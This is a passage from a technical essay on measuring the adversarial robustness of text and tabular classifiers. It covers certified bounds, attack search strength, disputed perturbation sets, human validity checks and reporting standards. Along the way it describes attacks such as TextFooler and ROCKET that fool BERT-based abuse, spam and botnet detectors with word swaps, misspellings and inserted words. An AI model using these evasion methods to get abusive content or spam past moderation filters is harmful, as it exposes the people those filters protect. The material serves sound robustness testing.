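|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

They describe the result as tighter certified robustness. But M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound without the second. The second sum can't be negative, so adding it can only make the bound looser. It could help if the first sum used the actual slopes at the original text, which may be much smaller than M. Penalising T during training might still make a network more robust in practice, even though the extra term doesn't improve the bound.

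Both papers describe their headline results as "certified robust accuracy", 84.3% in 2025 and 90.7% in 2026. These are in fact accuracies under the particle-swarm attack (PSO). Neither paper reports how many texts its bound certifies:

| Data, network and training | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PSO, as printed | Under PSO, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
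| IMDB, BiLSTM, ordinary | 89.1% | not reported | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM, IBP | 77.6% | not reported | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM, growth bound (2025) | 89.6% | not reported | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM, S-GBT (2026) | 88.4% | not reported | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo, CNN, ordinary | 72.6% | not reported | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Yahoo, CNN, IBP | 63.1% | not reported | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Yahoo, CNN, growth bound (2025) | 72.8% | not reported | 67.3% | 67.3% |
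| Yahoo, CNN, S-GBT (2026) | 63.3% | not reported | 90.7% | 57.4% |

The last column adjusts for different denominators. Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the network had classified correctly, so their 90.7% corresponds to about 0.633 × 0.907 = 57.4% of all texts. The figures they compare it with match those in the earlier paper, where Bouri and Saoud describe a random sample of test texts with no such restriction. If that description is complete, the reported gain of 23.4 percentage points on Yahoo becomes a loss of about 10, and the newer method does worse than the older one in all 12 combinations of dataset, network and attack.

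An attack result can't replace a certificate, because it gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound. The 2025 BiLSTM's accuracy on IMDB was 84.3% under PSO but 76.8% under PWWS, so no certificate covering both attacks' replacement words could reach 84.3%. Turning the growth bound into a certificate for this network would also require more work, because Bouri and Saoud calculate it only for the last step in each direction, and swaps earlier in the text affect that step through all the steps in between.

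Even so, the large difference from ordinary training suggests that gentler slopes make these attacks much less effective. It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain under a stronger search.

### Botnet traffic: a search that found nothing

The botnet dataset CTU shows how badly a weak search can mislead. Its rows describe traffic on a university network, with 756 features, of which the attacker can change 432, and 360 domain constraints. Simonetto and colleagues attacked five networks with the gradient attack CAPGD, the evolutionary search MOEVA and an older best-first search. The table shows the share of botnet rows that each network still detected:

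| Network | No attack | CAPGD | Best-first search | MOEVA, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

CAPGD found no valid adversarial example for any network. On its own, it would have suggested that TabNet's robust accuracy was 96.1%, when the true figure is zero. Both attacks had the same distance limit and constraints, so the difference comes entirely from how they search for adversarial examples.

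MOEVA's first results were misleading too. RLN's robust accuracy was 94.0% after 100 rounds of search, but it fell below 40% when Simonetto and colleagues doubled the search to 200 rounds. With 1,000 rounds, RLN and VIME both fell to zero. TabTransformer and STG withstood the 1,000-round search, but without a certificate or an exact method, nobody can tell whether they are robust or whether MOEVA just failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

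More gradient steps did not help CAPGD, and allowing larger changes made little difference to the combined attack, CAA. Simonetto and colleagues identify the large number of constraints as the main challenge of this dataset, so CAPGD may have become stuck among invalid rows. A tester could check this by rerunning CAPGD without the constraints. If it then fools the networks, the constraints are the obstacle, but if it still fails, the gradients are probably uninformative.

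RLN's drop to zero under a longer search also casts doubt on a result for adversarial training. Measured with the standard 100 rounds, VIME's robust accuracy on this dataset rose from 40.8% to 94.0% after adversarial training. RLN had the same score without adversarial training before the longer search. The training may have made VIME robust, or it may have made adversarial rows take longer to find.

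### Checking the strength of a search

**Combining different attacks brings the result closer to the worst case.** An input counts as broken if any attack breaks it. Suppose one attack breaks 300 of the 900 correctly classified reviews, another breaks 280, and 200 of those reviews are broken by both. Together they break 380, so robust accuracy is 52%, lower than with either attack alone. Combining attacks helps most when they work in different ways. Across their four datasets, Simonetto and colleagues found 477 inputs that only CAPGD broke and 953 that only MOEVA broke, while the best-first search added only five.

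The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many breakable reviews both attacks missed. In the example, both attacks broke 200 reviews, only the first broke another 100, and only the second broke another 80. If the two succeeded independently, both would have missed about 100 × 80 / 200 = 40 more breakable reviews. The real number is probably higher, because a review that is hard for one attack tends to be hard for others.

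Testers should plot attack success against the number of queries. If the curve is still rising when the query budget runs out, the reported robust accuracy depends on where the tester stopped. The budget should extend well beyond the first flat stretch, ideally to ten times the usual number of queries. However, a flat curve doesn't prove that the search was complete, since CAPGD's curve on the botnet data was flat at zero.

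Repeating a randomised attack can also show that it misses some breakable rows. VIME's 40.8% varied by 4.7 percentage points either way across runs, but the results would have been identical if every run had found all the breakable rows. Counting a row as broken if any run breaks it gives a lower, more accurate figure.

A tester can plant known weaknesses by wrapping the model in code that returns a wrong label whenever a chosen trigger appears, then count how many triggers the attack finds. Each trigger must satisfy the filter and the constraints, so that a perfect search would find it. For a 20-word sentence with five alternatives per word, the trigger might be two particular synonyms used together. If the attack may change every word, one in 36 permitted texts contains this pair, and 100 random tries find it about 94% of the time, though a greedy attack may never find it. If at most two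 words may change, only one in 4,851 permitted texts contains the pair, and 100 random tries find it about 2% of the time.

The tester should therefore plant several kinds of trigger, including single words, pairs of words, and triggers that gradually lower the model's confidence as the attack gets closer. If an attack misses many of them, its search is weak. But an attack that finds 90% of them won't necessarily find 90% of the model's real weaknesses, which may be very different from the planted triggers.

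## Measuring robustness when the valid changes are disputed

Certificates and exhaustive checks show how well an attack searches a perturbation set, but the tester must first decide which changes belong in the set. Researchers disagree about which word swaps and paraphrases to allow, and a stricter filter can lower an attack's success rate by 70 percentage points or more without any change to the model.

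### What stricter filters did to TextFooler

Morris and colleagues distinguish four kinds of constraint that a tester can place on an attack, using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- **Meaning:** "a winter's day" breaks this constraint.
- **Grammar:** "Shall I compares thee" breaks it.
- **Overlap:** a heavily misspelled version changes too many characters.
- **Non-suspicion:** "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that someone has altered the line.

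The right constraints depend on the situation. Someone who wants a plagiarised essay to get past a checker needs correct grammar, while people who download an illegal PDF don't mind visible alterations.

Morris and colleagues then tested whether TextFooler and the Genetic Attack met the constraints that their creators claimed. They drew 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten crowd workers rated each example from 1 to 5 for how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The required average was 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the Genetic Attack's 2.70. LanguageTool found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the Genetic Attack's had more errors than the originals. The errors included some that people rarely make, such as "a grates".

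The word "similar" was deliberately left out of the question because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose the thresholds for the stricter TextFooler-Adj. People first rated whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, which led to a minimum word similarity of 0.9. (Morris and colleagues give the original threshold as 0.5, Jin and colleagues as 0.7.) Keeping word similarity at 0.9, they then generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. They chose 0.98, where raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They also added LanguageTool as a filter and left the greedy search unchanged.

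The table shows the results against BERT. SNLI, like MNLI, tests whether one sentence follows from another.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler-Adj | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Texts with added grammar errors, TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
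| Attack success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Attack success, TextFooler-Adj | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

Judges who saw a mix of original and altered short reviews also found TextFooler-Adj's changes harder to spot. They told the two kinds of review apart 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with TextFooler-Adj, where guessing would give 50%. The paper also reports that grammar errors fell to zero, but this was guaranteed because LanguageTool was used both to filter the texts and to count their errors.

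Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. The fall in success supports this only in part, because a strict filter also rejects good swaps. Their appendix lists ten randomly chosen attacks on short reviews. In one, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which arguably reverses the verdict. In another, it changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept. The strict version failed on both reviews. Chiang and Lee found that only 4.3% of the strict version's swaps were synonyms in the right sense, which also suggests that its thresholds select poorly for meaning. The 13.9% is therefore the success rate under the strict version's rules, and the share of reviews on which some meaning-preserving swap could fool the model may be higher.

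Removing one filter at a time shows which of them mattered:

| Filter removed | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

(The paper gives MNLI's starting figure as both 14.8% and 14.3%.)

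The word threshold caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even though a text still needed a sentence similarity of 0.98. Reporting only the sentence threshold would therefore mislead readers about how strict the test was. The grammar checker, LanguageTool, had a small effect, probably because it missed most ungrammatical texts, since 43% of the swaps that Chiang and Lee found in the strict version's texts were other forms of the same word. A less likely explanation is that the other filters had already rejected most ungrammatical texts.

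The two attacks also differed as sources of training data. From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the strict version produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding the strict version's examples raised it slightly. Neither set made BERT measurably more robust. Jin and colleagues had reported that such training improved robustness. Morris and colleagues found that their own results varied a lot between runs, and they suggest that the earlier gain may have come from a single lucky run.

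### When search and filters change together

TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the Genetic Attack's because of its looser rules, not its greedy search. Morris and colleagues showed this by running both search methods under both sets of filters, on 1,000 short film reviews:

| Filters | Search | Attack success | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
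| TextFooler | genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TextFooler-Adj | greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TextFooler-Adj | genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

If one paper had published only the first row and another only the last, greedy search would appear 79 percentage points better, although it does worse under either set of filters. Changing the filters changes the result by about 80 points, while changing the search method changes it by at most four.

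With about 1,000 reviews, genetic search's 1.4-point advantage under the strict filters could be chance. Genetic search also used 42 times as many queries under the loose filters and 164 times as many under the strict ones, so the comparison doesn't show which method would succeed more often with the same number of queries. The paper also gives two success rates for the original TextFooler on short reviews, 86.6% and 91.1%, and they differ by more than the two search methods do.

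### The same meaning, or only the same label?

Requiring the same meaning has the advantage of not depending on the task. If someone claims that harmless rewording can fool a model, the rewording has to be harmless for any reader, whatever the labels are.

The objection to requiring that changes preserve meaning is that this excludes some clear mistakes. If a classifier calls "a dull film" negative and "a dull comedy" positive, it is wrong about the second, even though the two phrases differ in meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore count an example as valid if people give it the original label, and treat meaning as a separate question.

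An attack can preserve a text's label without preserving much of its meaning. In the survey, readers assigned the original sentiment to texts altered by the Kuleshov attack, an early greedy word-swapping method, about as often as they did to unaltered texts. But they rated how well the meaning was preserved at only 2.09, on a scale where 2 meant "somehow" and 3 meant "almost". A tester who asks readers only about labels would therefore accept nearly all of this attack's successes, including many that would be rejected if the tester also asked about meaning.

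Defenders of the meaning test can reply that the label test depends on how coarse the labels are. Changing "terrible" to "mediocre" leaves a review negative with two labels, but may move it from one star to two with five. A model that passes the two-label test may still be unreliable when someone uses it to summarise the same reviews.

Automatic meaning checks also have trouble with typos. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, point out that a similarity or fluency threshold may reject a review containing "chancs" and "takke", although real users make such typos and readers understand them. Yet they count a TextBugger version of the same review as invalid because it has many more misspellings, including "lve", "cances" and "pay5". Researchers who accept typos therefore still have to decide how many to allow.

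In their review, Dyrmishi and colleagues also ask whether a changed table row looks plausible to an expert. A slightly higher income may leave a loan applicant in the same risk category but look odd beside the applicant's stated job and expenses. This matters mainly if a loan officer reads the application.

### What a real attacker needs

Another way to settle which changes to allow is to ask what attackers want. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. They describe five sets of rules, from the tightest to the loosest:

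- The attacker receives an input and may make only changes that a person can't detect.
- The attacker receives an input and may change it in any way that preserves its content. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because the viewers just want to see the fight.
- The attacker may submit any input that looks genuine to a person.
- The attacker may submit any input that carries a certain payload. Spam has to advertise something, and malware has to run.
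- The attacker may submit anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need undetectable changes and found no convincing case, although the rules in well over fifty papers on defences came closest to requiring such changes. In one of their examples, knocking over a stop sign takes no skill and always works, whereas making subtle stickers that fool a self-driving car takes skill.

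Under the last three sets of rules, attackers don't start from a randomly chosen test input. A spammer, for example, writes the message from scratch, and one message that gets through can go to a million people. Robust accuracy describes this threat poorly because it is a share of test inputs. But if a test drops the starting input and lets the attacker submit anything, the attacker can defeat every model that makes any mistakes. A test like this has to measure something else, such as how much effort it takes to find a message that gets through.

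Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, apply this reasoning to text. They rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful message and using few queries above making small changes and writing fluently. They collected ten datasets on five security-related tasks, including spam, fake reviews and abusive posts. Their simple attack, ROCKET, adds harmless words such as "peace" to the text, then inserts spaces and symbols or misspells words until the label changes.

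The table compares ROCKET with older attacks on a BERT classifier of abusive tweets. Every attack used only the classifier's labels. People scored how well abusive texts kept their harmful message after the attack, with a maximum score of 2.

| Attack | Success | Queries | Message preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 |
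| DeepWordBug (misspells words), stronger setting | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

DeepWordBug has the highest success rate, but ROCKET is the better choice for someone who wants the insult to keep its meaning. BERT-Attack fools the classifier more than half the time, but mostly with texts that no longer convey their original message. Success rates also depend on the task, as no attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of texts in either spam dataset.

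ROCKET's visible edits suit an abusive post better than a fake news story, which has to convince its readers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that they tested only one model. ROCKET chooses which words to add by counting which ones are common in harmless texts, so the attacker needs a collection of such texts, although Chen and colleagues describe the method as needing no outside knowledge.

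The attacker's goals are a good basis for testing a moderation filter, and cost limits suit a lender worried about forged documents. The attacker's goals are less useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model understands ordinary rewording, because no attacker is involved and the label or meaning test fits the question better.

### Counting over-robustness as a failure

These tests detect only predictions that change when they should not, so they miss over-robustness. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that defending against ordinary attacks can make over-robustness more common. They search within a distance limit for changed inputs that people would label differently from the original but the model labels the same.

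Their main evidence comes from images of handwritten digits. One network had a certified robust accuracy of 87% when every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered 100 test images within that limit, moving each one towards a similar image of a different digit. The network gave 96 of them their original label, but its labels matched people's in only 63% of cases (60% in the paper's introduction). On 50 images that one of the researchers edited by hand, agreement was 12%. The proof behind the 87% figure is correct, but it covers images that people no longer see as the same digit.

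A tighter limit doesn't solve the problem if the size of a change is a poor measure of how much it alters the meaning. In text, a limit of one changed word allows a swap that reverses a review's meaning but excludes ten harmless swaps made together. A model that withstands every change within the limit must give the reversed review its original label, and the test doesn't penalize the model for failing on the ten harmless swaps.

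Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no distance measure can avoid this unless it is good enough to solve the task itself. A perfect measure would always place two inputs with the same label closer together than two with different labels. With such a measure and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify every new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. A better similarity score can therefore reduce the disagreement between distance and label, but building one that removes it would be as hard as building a perfect classifier.

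The tested networks showed this trade-off. Of the images altered at the limit of 0.4 that people gave a new label, an ordinary network also gave the new label to 51%, and a defended one, Binary-ABS, to 8%. All the defended networks gave the new label less often than the ordinary one.

Handwritten digits are far simpler than text, and 0.4 is a large limit, but the effect also appeared in networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1. In related work, training CLIP on unrestricted typos made it confuse "bear" with "beer", and Gosch and colleagues measured over-robustness directly on artificial graphs.

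Attackers can exploit this kind of error if they can choose the starting input, as Gilmer and colleagues assume for spam. For example, they can take a comment that a moderation filter accepts and change one word to make it abusive. If the filter still accepts the edited comment, the abuse gets through.

Measuring over-robustness requires texts whose correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues point to a study in which people changed the meaning of documents with as few edits as possible, and the same method would work for creating a test. Evaluators should report the result and robust accuracy as separate figures, because an average would hide when a model does well on one and badly on the other.

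### A separate result for each perturbation set

A tester doesn't have to choose one definition of a valid change. Suppose a forum tests its filter for abusive comments on 1,000 such comments, of which the filter flags 900. The tester defines three perturbation sets, each of which contains the one before, and treats every member as valid for now:

| Permitted changes | Search | Comments broken | Attack success | Robust accuracy |
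|---|---|---|---|---|
| One character edit | every possibility | 180 | 20% | 72.0% |
| Up to three character edits | greedy, with restarts | 405 | 45% | 49.5% |
| The same, plus swaps for similar words | greedy, with restarts | 765 | 85% | 13.5% |

A reader who accepts typos as valid changes but doubts word swaps can use the second row and ignore the third. Because the drop between the two rows is large, the validity of word swaps is the question most worth debating.

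With an exact search, robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same as the set grows. Let S(x) be the smaller set for comment x and T(x) the larger one. A comment counts as robust under T if the filter flags every version in T(x). Since every version in S(x) is also in T(x), the comment is then robust under S as well. Therefore:

if S(x) ⊆ T(x) for every x, then RA(T) ≤ RA(S)

An incomplete search can break this rule. If the third search had found only 380 breakable comments because it had to cover a much larger set with the same number of queries, robust accuracy would have risen from 49.5% to 52%. Gilmer and colleagues call it hardness inversion when a model appears more robust against a stronger attacker, and they treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. The tester should start the larger search from the texts that succeeded in the smaller one and count those comments as broken.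 Robust accuracy then can't rise, but the larger search may still miss many adversarial examples.

Sometimes neither of two disputed sets of changes contains the other. If one person accepts only typos and another accepts only synonyms, the tester needs a result for each set and a third for a set that allows both. The third test may find errors that the other two miss, because it allows a typo and a synonym in the same comment.

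Chen and colleagues use a related approach in RobTest, a toolkit that scores a model separately for eight kinds of change, such as typos, synonyms and altered sentence structure. For each kind, RobTest generates at least 100 versions of a text at every degree of perturbation. It then reports how often the model gets every version right and the average share of versions the model gets right. The average is more relevant to ordinary users, who don't search for the worst version.

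RobTest then combines the scores θ for the different degrees, working from the largest changes to the smallest:

V₁ = θ₁, Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

If a model scores 30% under large changes, 50% under medium ones and 80% under small ones, β = 0.5 gives V₂ = 40% and a final score of 60%. Small changes count most because Chen and colleagues expect them to be valid more often. They advise using a smaller β for high-stakes uses, to put more weight on large changes, but a smaller β in their formula puts less weight on them. The final score rises to 73% with β = 0.2 and falls to 43% with β = 0.8. Publishing the separate scores avoids this problem and lets readers choose their own weights.

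### Correcting a success rate with human labels

The third set in the forum's test includes many swaps that may have removed the abuse. To find out how many, the tester draws 200 of the 765 successes at random and shows them to moderators, who find that 144 are still abusive. The valid share is 144/200 = 72%, so:

**corrected success rate = 0.85 × 0.72 ≈ 61%**

With a sample of 200, the 95% interval for the valid share runs from about 65% to 78% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). Multiplying this interval by 0.85 gives a corrected success rate of 56% to 66%. Robust accuracy rises from 13.5% to about 35%, with an interval of roughly 30% to 40%.

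This interval accounts only for chance in which successes the moderators saw, not for the choice of test comments or the moderators' mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of valid comments and 10% of invalid ones, a true valid share of 77.5% would produce the observed 72%, because 0.775 × 0.9 + 0.225 × 0.1 = 0.72. The corrected success rate would then be 66%, at the top of the interval. The tester can estimate the moderators' error rate by mixing in comments whose label nobody disputes.

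Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, used a similar correction for systems that check claims against Wikipedia. They multiplied each attack's average effect on six systems by the share of its claims that were grammatical and correctly labelled, judged from about 100 claims per attack:

| Source of claims | Uncorrected score | Correct claims | Corrected score |
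|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Unaltered claims | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Automatically learned rules, best version | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Word swaps plus machine paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

The correction moved the strongest attack to last place, below claims that nobody had altered. (Unaltered claims score so high because this measure includes errors that the systems make without any attack.)

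However, Thorne and colleagues sampled from all the claims an attack generated, not just the ones the systems got wrong. Their correction therefore assumes that systems fail equally often on correct and incorrect claims. In practice, when a claim has the wrong label, a sensible answer usually counts as an error. Suppose the systems "failed" on 90% of the incorrect paraphrases. Those failures would account for 0.66 × 0.90 = 59.4 points of the uncorrected 65.6%, leaving only 6.2 points for correct claims instead of 22.3. Sampling only from the successful attacks, as in the forum's test, avoids this assumption.

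Correcting for invalid texts can lower an attack's success rate considerably. Chen and colleagues found that only 20.0% of the texts from a synonym attack were valid, compared with 31.5% from a typo attack and 25.5% from an attack that takes candidates from a language model. At these shares, an 85% success rate would fall to 17%, 27% and 22%, respectively.

A corrected rate can also make a model look safer than it is, as with the spam filter at the start, because the attack may have stopped at an invalid example before reaching a valid one. Suppose the tester resumes the search on the 56 comments that the moderators rejected and finds valid examples for 21 of them. The valid share rises from 144 to 165 out of 200, and the corrected success rate rises from 61% to 70%.

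Comparing nested sets can reveal the same problem without a new search. Suppose the moderators apply the stricter meaning test and accept only 70 of the 200 successes from the third set. The corrected rate is then 0.85 × 0.35 ≈ 30%. They also check 100 successes from the second set, which allows only typos, and accept 95, so its corrected rate is 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 43%. The third set contains the second, so at least as many comments must be breakable in it. The 30% is too low because the attack often stopped at a word swap that changed the comment's meaning when a typo that preserved it would have worked.

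### When groups of judges disagree

Raters may disagree widely about which changes are valid, and a single validity share doesn't show this. In Morris and colleagues' study, ten people rated each text by choosing one of five answers. The most popular answer received an average of only 5.1 votes for texts from the original attacks and 5.6 for texts from TextFooler-Adj.

Some disagreement is noise, but some follows differences between groups. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, proficiency in English affected how often people suspected a text more than how they labelled it. People with professional proficiency suspected 64.6% of the altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for people with limited working proficiency. A tester could therefore combine these groups when measuring labels, but should separate them when measuring suspicion.

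For the forum's filter, people whom the comments target may recognise insults that moderators miss. Suppose a panel of such people judges the same 200 successes:

| | Targeted panel: still abusive | Targeted panel: no longer abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators: still abusive | 138 | 6 |
| Moderators: no longer abusive | 30 | 26 |

The targeted panel accepts 168 examples and the moderators 144, which gives corrected success rates of 71% and 61%. The panels disagree on 36 comments, 30 of which only the targeted panel accepts. If the panels differed only by chance, each would be the only one to accept about 18, so the difference is almost certainly real. Averaging the rates would give 66%, which matches neither panel's judgements. Reporting both lets the forum decide whose judgement should count. The report can also give a range, from 59% if both panels must accept an example to 74% if either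 is enough.

Reporting results separately for each group makes sense only if the groups answer the same question about the same texts. Changing the question can affect the results far more than changing the judges, as with the estimates of 86% and 4% for TextFooler.

### What a test report should state

A report on the forum's filter could contain the following entries. The figures are invented, but the entries show how much detail another tester would need to repeat the test or disagree with it.

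| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how easily users can get abusive comments past the filter |
| System | Filter version 3.2, including the step that converts look-alike characters and removes invisible ones |
| Test data | 1,000 abusive comments drawn at random from last year's reports; the filter flags 900 of them, and 4% of harmless comments |
| Attacker's access | Label only; up to 5,000 queries per comment |
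| Permitted changes | Set 1: one character edit. Set 2: up to three. Set 3: the same, plus up to four swaps from the 50 nearest words in a named embedding table |
| Filter | Word similarity of at least 0.7; no sentence or grammar check |
| Search | Set 1: every possibility. Sets 2 and 3: greedy, five restarts, starting from successes in the smaller set |
| Uncorrected robust accuracy | 72.0%, 49.5% and 13.5% of all 1,000 comments |
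| Strength of the search | In set 3, success rose from 83% to 85% between 2,500 and 5,000 queries; the set 2 search, limited to one edit, found 171 of the 180 comments that set 1 proved breakable |
| Human check of set 3 | 200 random successes; "Is this comment abusive?"; three judges per panel, majority vote; 50 undisputed comments mixed in |
| Corrected success rate, set 3 | Moderators: 61% (56% to 66%). Targeted panel: 71% (67% to 75%) |
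| After resuming the search on rejected comments | Moderators: 70% |
| Over-robustness | Volunteers made 100 accepted comments abusive by changing one word; the filter still accepted 38 |
| Not tested | Paraphrases, images, languages other than English, comments written from scratch |

Current standards largely leave the assessor to decide which changes to permit, how long to search, and whose judgement of validity to accept. Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify a perturbation set, an attack or a minimum robust accuracy. The draft third part of ISO/IEC 24029 names two gradient attacks, but they do not by themselves produce real words or possible table rows. Two careful assessors could test the forum's filter and report robust accuracies of 72% and 13.5% solely because they allowed different changes.
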